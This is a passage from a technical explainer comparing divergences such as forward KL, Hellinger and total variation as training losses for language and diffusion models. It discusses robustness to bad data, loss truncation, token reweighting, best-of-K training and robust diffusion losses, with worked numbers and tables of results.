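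This robustness helps only if the model can't represent the garbage alongside the good data. A perfectly flexible model that minimises TV reproduces the garbage 1% of the time, just as it would under forward KL. A single bell curve has to choose. If 99% of the data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 1% lie around 10 with the same spread, forward KL gives a curve with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1.41. H² and TV leave the mean at almost exactly 0 and the standard deviation at about 1. (The density power divergence has a similar effect and needs only samples.)

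Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, argue that statisticians should choose the divergence to suit the decisions they face, since every model is an approximation. If a model's TV from the truth is ε, and the value of any result lies between 0 and 1, then someone who makes the best decision according to the model does at most 2ε worse on average than with the best possible decision. For the model in the table, this bound is 0.02, even though its forward KL is much larger. Forward KL is a better guide when losses have no limit, as in setting betting odds, because an event with almost no probability under the model can be ruinous.

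Robustness has a drawback, because TV treats a rare but valid example the same way as an error. If the 1% were correct text in a little-used language, a model that couldn't write that language would still have a TV of only 0.01. Jewson and colleagues also note that bounded losses can need more data to correct a poor starting belief, because they give a very bad model and a slightly worse one almost the same score.

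### What a low forward KL guarantees

A low forward KL guarantees that H² and TV are low too:

H² ≤ KL(p‖q) ≤ log(1 + χ²(p‖q)) and TV ≤ √(KL(p‖q)/2).

The first inequality follows from Jensen's inequality and the fact that −log u is at least 1 − u:

KL(p‖q) = −2·E_p[log √(q/p)] ≥ −2·log Σ√(pq) ≥ 2 − 2·Σ√(pq) = H².

The upper limit holds because the average of log(p/q) over the data is at most the logarithm of the average of p/q, and the average of p/q is 1 + χ²(p‖q). The bound on TV is Pinsker's inequality. In the three-outcome example, H² is 0.213, forward KL is 0.374 and its upper limit, log(1.66), is 0.507. TV is 0.40, and its bound is 0.432.

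TV is the largest error in the probability of any event, so by Pinsker's inequality a model with a forward KL of 0.02 gets no event's probability wrong by more than 0.1. This bound is useful for a single prediction but not for long texts. If forward KL is 0.1 per token, the average TV between the two next-token distributions is at most 0.22. Over a thousand tokens, forward KL adds up to 100 and the bound on TV becomes 7.1, which is uninformative because TV never exceeds 1.

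Forward KL also penalises a model for producing nonsense, but only mildly. If a fraction b of the model's outputs could never occur in the data, forward KL is at least −log(1 − b), so a model that produces nonsense 5% of the time may have a forward KL of only 0.051.

A model with a small forward KL can still have a large or infinite reverse KL or χ² divergence. If the model gives probability 0.001 to something that never occurs in the data and is otherwise perfect, its forward KL is 0.001, but its reverse KL and χ²(q‖p) are infinite. If one data point in 10,000 comes from a region to which the model gives probability 10⁻¹², forward KL is 0.0017, but χ²(p‖q) is 10,000.

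### Replacing cross-entropy on text

Several researchers have tried to make language models more robust to bad text without a teacher model to supply p(x). They kept the average over data points and used the model's own probabilities to guess which text to ignore.

In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) checked 300 headlines from a standard data set for generating news headlines and found that 35% contained facts missing from the article, such as the day of the week. A model trained to match such headlines has to learn to make up facts. The headlines with facts missing from the article had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others.

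Their method, loss truncation, first trains a model normally. It then keeps a running estimate of the loss that a chosen fraction c of recent examples exceeds, and skips every example above it. They prove that

TV² ≤ ½·KL(p′‖q) + 2c + c²,

where p′ is the data distribution after removing any fraction c. If the model can produce everything except 1% of the data, forward KL is infinite, but this bound limits TV to 0.14.

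The headline experiments used c = 0.6. The bound on TV is then at least 1.25, which guarantees nothing because TV never exceeds 1, so the evidence for the method is experimental. The truncated model's headlines were harder to distinguish from human ones than those from ordinary training, scoring 0.58 against 0.55 on a measure that combines human ratings of quality with a statistical test of diversity. Quality rose from 0.58 to 0.70 and diversity fell from 0.98 to 0.88. When the model also discarded its less likely headlines, the remaining ones scored 3.79 for factual accuracy, above the 3.63 of the human headlines, but the combined score fell to 0.04 because the headlines had become too similar to one another.

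Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, tried to minimise TV itself. They first bound the TV over whole texts by the sum of the next-token TVs. The gradient of a next-token TV can be written with a weight of −q(x)/p(x) on ∇θ log q(x) when q(x) is below p(x), and zero otherwise. Since p(x) is unknown, they replace p with a mixture that gives a share γ to the token that actually occurred and 1 − γ to the model's own distribution. The loss on each token, −log q(x), is then multiplied by

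q(x) / (γ + (1 − γ)·q(x)).

With γ = 0.1, a token has a weight of 0.91 if the model gives it probability 0.5, and 0.01 if the model gives it probability 0.001. Ji and colleagues set a minimum weight so that an untrained model can still learn. They report better translations, summaries and stories than with ordinary training, and no loss of diversity.

However, this loss is local (it uses only the observed token's probability) and isn't the log loss, so it doesn't have the same best model as TV. Loss truncation has the same problem, as does GOLD, a 2021 method with a variant that weights each token by √q(x). If we treat A, B and C as the possible next tokens and ignore minimum weights, a perfectly flexible model learns these probabilities:

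| Training loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, or TV itself | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| Ji and colleagues' loss, γ = 0.1 | 0.556 | 0.422 | 0.022 |
| GOLD | 0.595 | 0.381 | 0.024 |
| Loss truncation, c = 0.1 | 0.556 | 0.444 | 0 |

All three methods make the rare token rarer, whether it is an error or not.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion using precision and recall. Precision measures how much of the model's output is plausible under the data, and recall measures how much of the data the model covers. They show that all three methods favour precision. They argue for favouring recall instead, because a developer can raise precision after training by lowering the temperature, which makes likely tokens more likely.

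Raising the temperature is a poor way to regain recall. Suppose 100 tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 are acceptable, and a model splits 99.9% of its probability equally among them and 0.1% equally among the rest. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability by its square root and rescales, which gives the unacceptable tokens half of the total. Verine and colleagues therefore reverse the existing losses to favour recall. In most of their experiments, the new losses improved recall and could give a better balance of precision and recall once the temperature was adjusted.

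Reverse KL has done badly in pre-training. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* describes early experiments in which the researchers minimised it by mistake. The models quickly collapsed and their outputs all looked alike, with lower reverse KL but higher forward KL. The post doesn't explain how the experiments obtained p(x), so it is hard to say how far the result generalises. Its author knows of few successes with reverse KL in pre-training.

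### Best of K

*Explorative Modeling* (Gladstone, Ji and Du, 2026) avoids the density ratio by searching for matches between data and model outputs. In the forward version, the model generates K candidates for each data point, and training improves only the closest one. In the reverse version, the model generates one output, and training moves it towards the closest of K data points.

Suppose the data are −2.5 or 2.5, equally often, and a network that turns random noise into a number is trained on squared error. For each data point, the network generates K candidates, and only the closest is corrected. With K = 1, the best output is always 0, which never occurs in the data. With larger K, some noise inputs can lead to −2.5 and others to 2.5. If each candidate is equally likely to be on either side, then with K = 8 all the candidates land on the wrong side only 0.4% of the time.

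The forward version is still maximum likelihood if training uses a smooth average over the K candidates instead of only the best one. The model's density is then a mixture of bell curves, one centred on each candidate, and the loss is the log loss of that mixture. Changing K changes the density, but the divergence is still forward KL. If training uses only the best candidate and K is very large, the objective requires only that some output be near every data point, and it no longer controls how often each kind of output appears.

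The reverse version minimises reverse KL to a smoothed copy of the data, plus the entropy of the model's outputs. The entropy term favours less varied outputs, so the model that minimises the total always produces the same output. Subtracting the entropy would leave only the reverse KL, but the developer would have to estimate the entropy.

Gladstone and colleagues used the forward version in their main experiments. Added to a strong diffusion recipe for ImageNet, it matched the original's final quality with 6.2 times fewer training samples and 4.1 times less computation. With two candidates, the Fréchet inception distance without guidance fell from 1.55 to 1.43. With guidance it rose slightly, from 1.16 to 1.19, although a broader measure of image quality improved. With eight candidates, a diffusion language model reached lower perplexity at equal entropy. Gains for ordinary next-token models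 have been modest so far. Gladstone and colleagues suggest this is because the full preceding text already narrows the choice of next token and cross-entropy can represent several likely tokens at once.

### Robust losses for diffusion models

Diffusion training allows a density ratio to be computed without a classifier. *Robust Diffusion Models via Divergence-Induced Weighted Denoising* (Li and Dong, 2026) starts from the two normal distributions that training compares at each denoising step, one for a known training image and one for the model. The two have equal variance, and the KL divergence between them, m, is the usual weighted squared error. The log of their density ratio is normally distributed with mean −m and variance 2m, so any f-divergence between them depends only on m.

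For forward KL, the loss is the error m itself, which gives standard diffusion training. For squared Hellinger, scaled to match KL for small errors, the loss is 4(1 − e^(−m/4)). The developer therefore multiplies each example's usual gradient by e^(−m/4). An example with an error of 0.1 keeps 98% of its gradient, and one with an error of 20 keeps less than 1%.

The resulting loss is not the squared Hellinger distance between the data and the model. Each comparison uses one training image, much as Ji and colleagues use one observed token, so giving less weight to large errors also changes which model minimises the loss. Adding up the steps gives a bound on forward KL, but Li and Dong justify the sum for other divergences only when the errors are small, where all of these losses are nearly the same.

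They tested the losses on CIFAR-10 after corrupting some of the training images with noise, blur and changes in contrast. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the Fréchet inception distance over three runs, where lower is better. The last column is for the divergence with f(t) = e^(1−t) + t − 2, which discounts large errors slightly more than Hellinger.

| Corrupted images | Forward KL | Squared Hellinger | Negative exponential |
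|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4 ± 12.3 | 31.8 ± 1.7 | 32.4 ± 2.4 |
| 10% | 48.8 ± 11.0 | 40.5 ± 5.7 | 39.8 ± 3.8 |
| 20% | 67.7 ± 32.6 | 66.5 ± 27.9 | 62.2 ± 18.3 |
| 30% | 93.0 ± 29.6 | 91.9 ± 33.4 | 77.5 ± 19.7 |

The robust losses have better averages in every row, but the runs vary so much that three per setting are too few to establish the size of the gain. In a separate comparison at 30% corruption, with a single run of each loss, squared Hellinger scored 56.2 and two standard robust losses, Huber and clipped squared error, scored 94.0 and 90.5. Squared Hellinger's average over three runs was 91.9.
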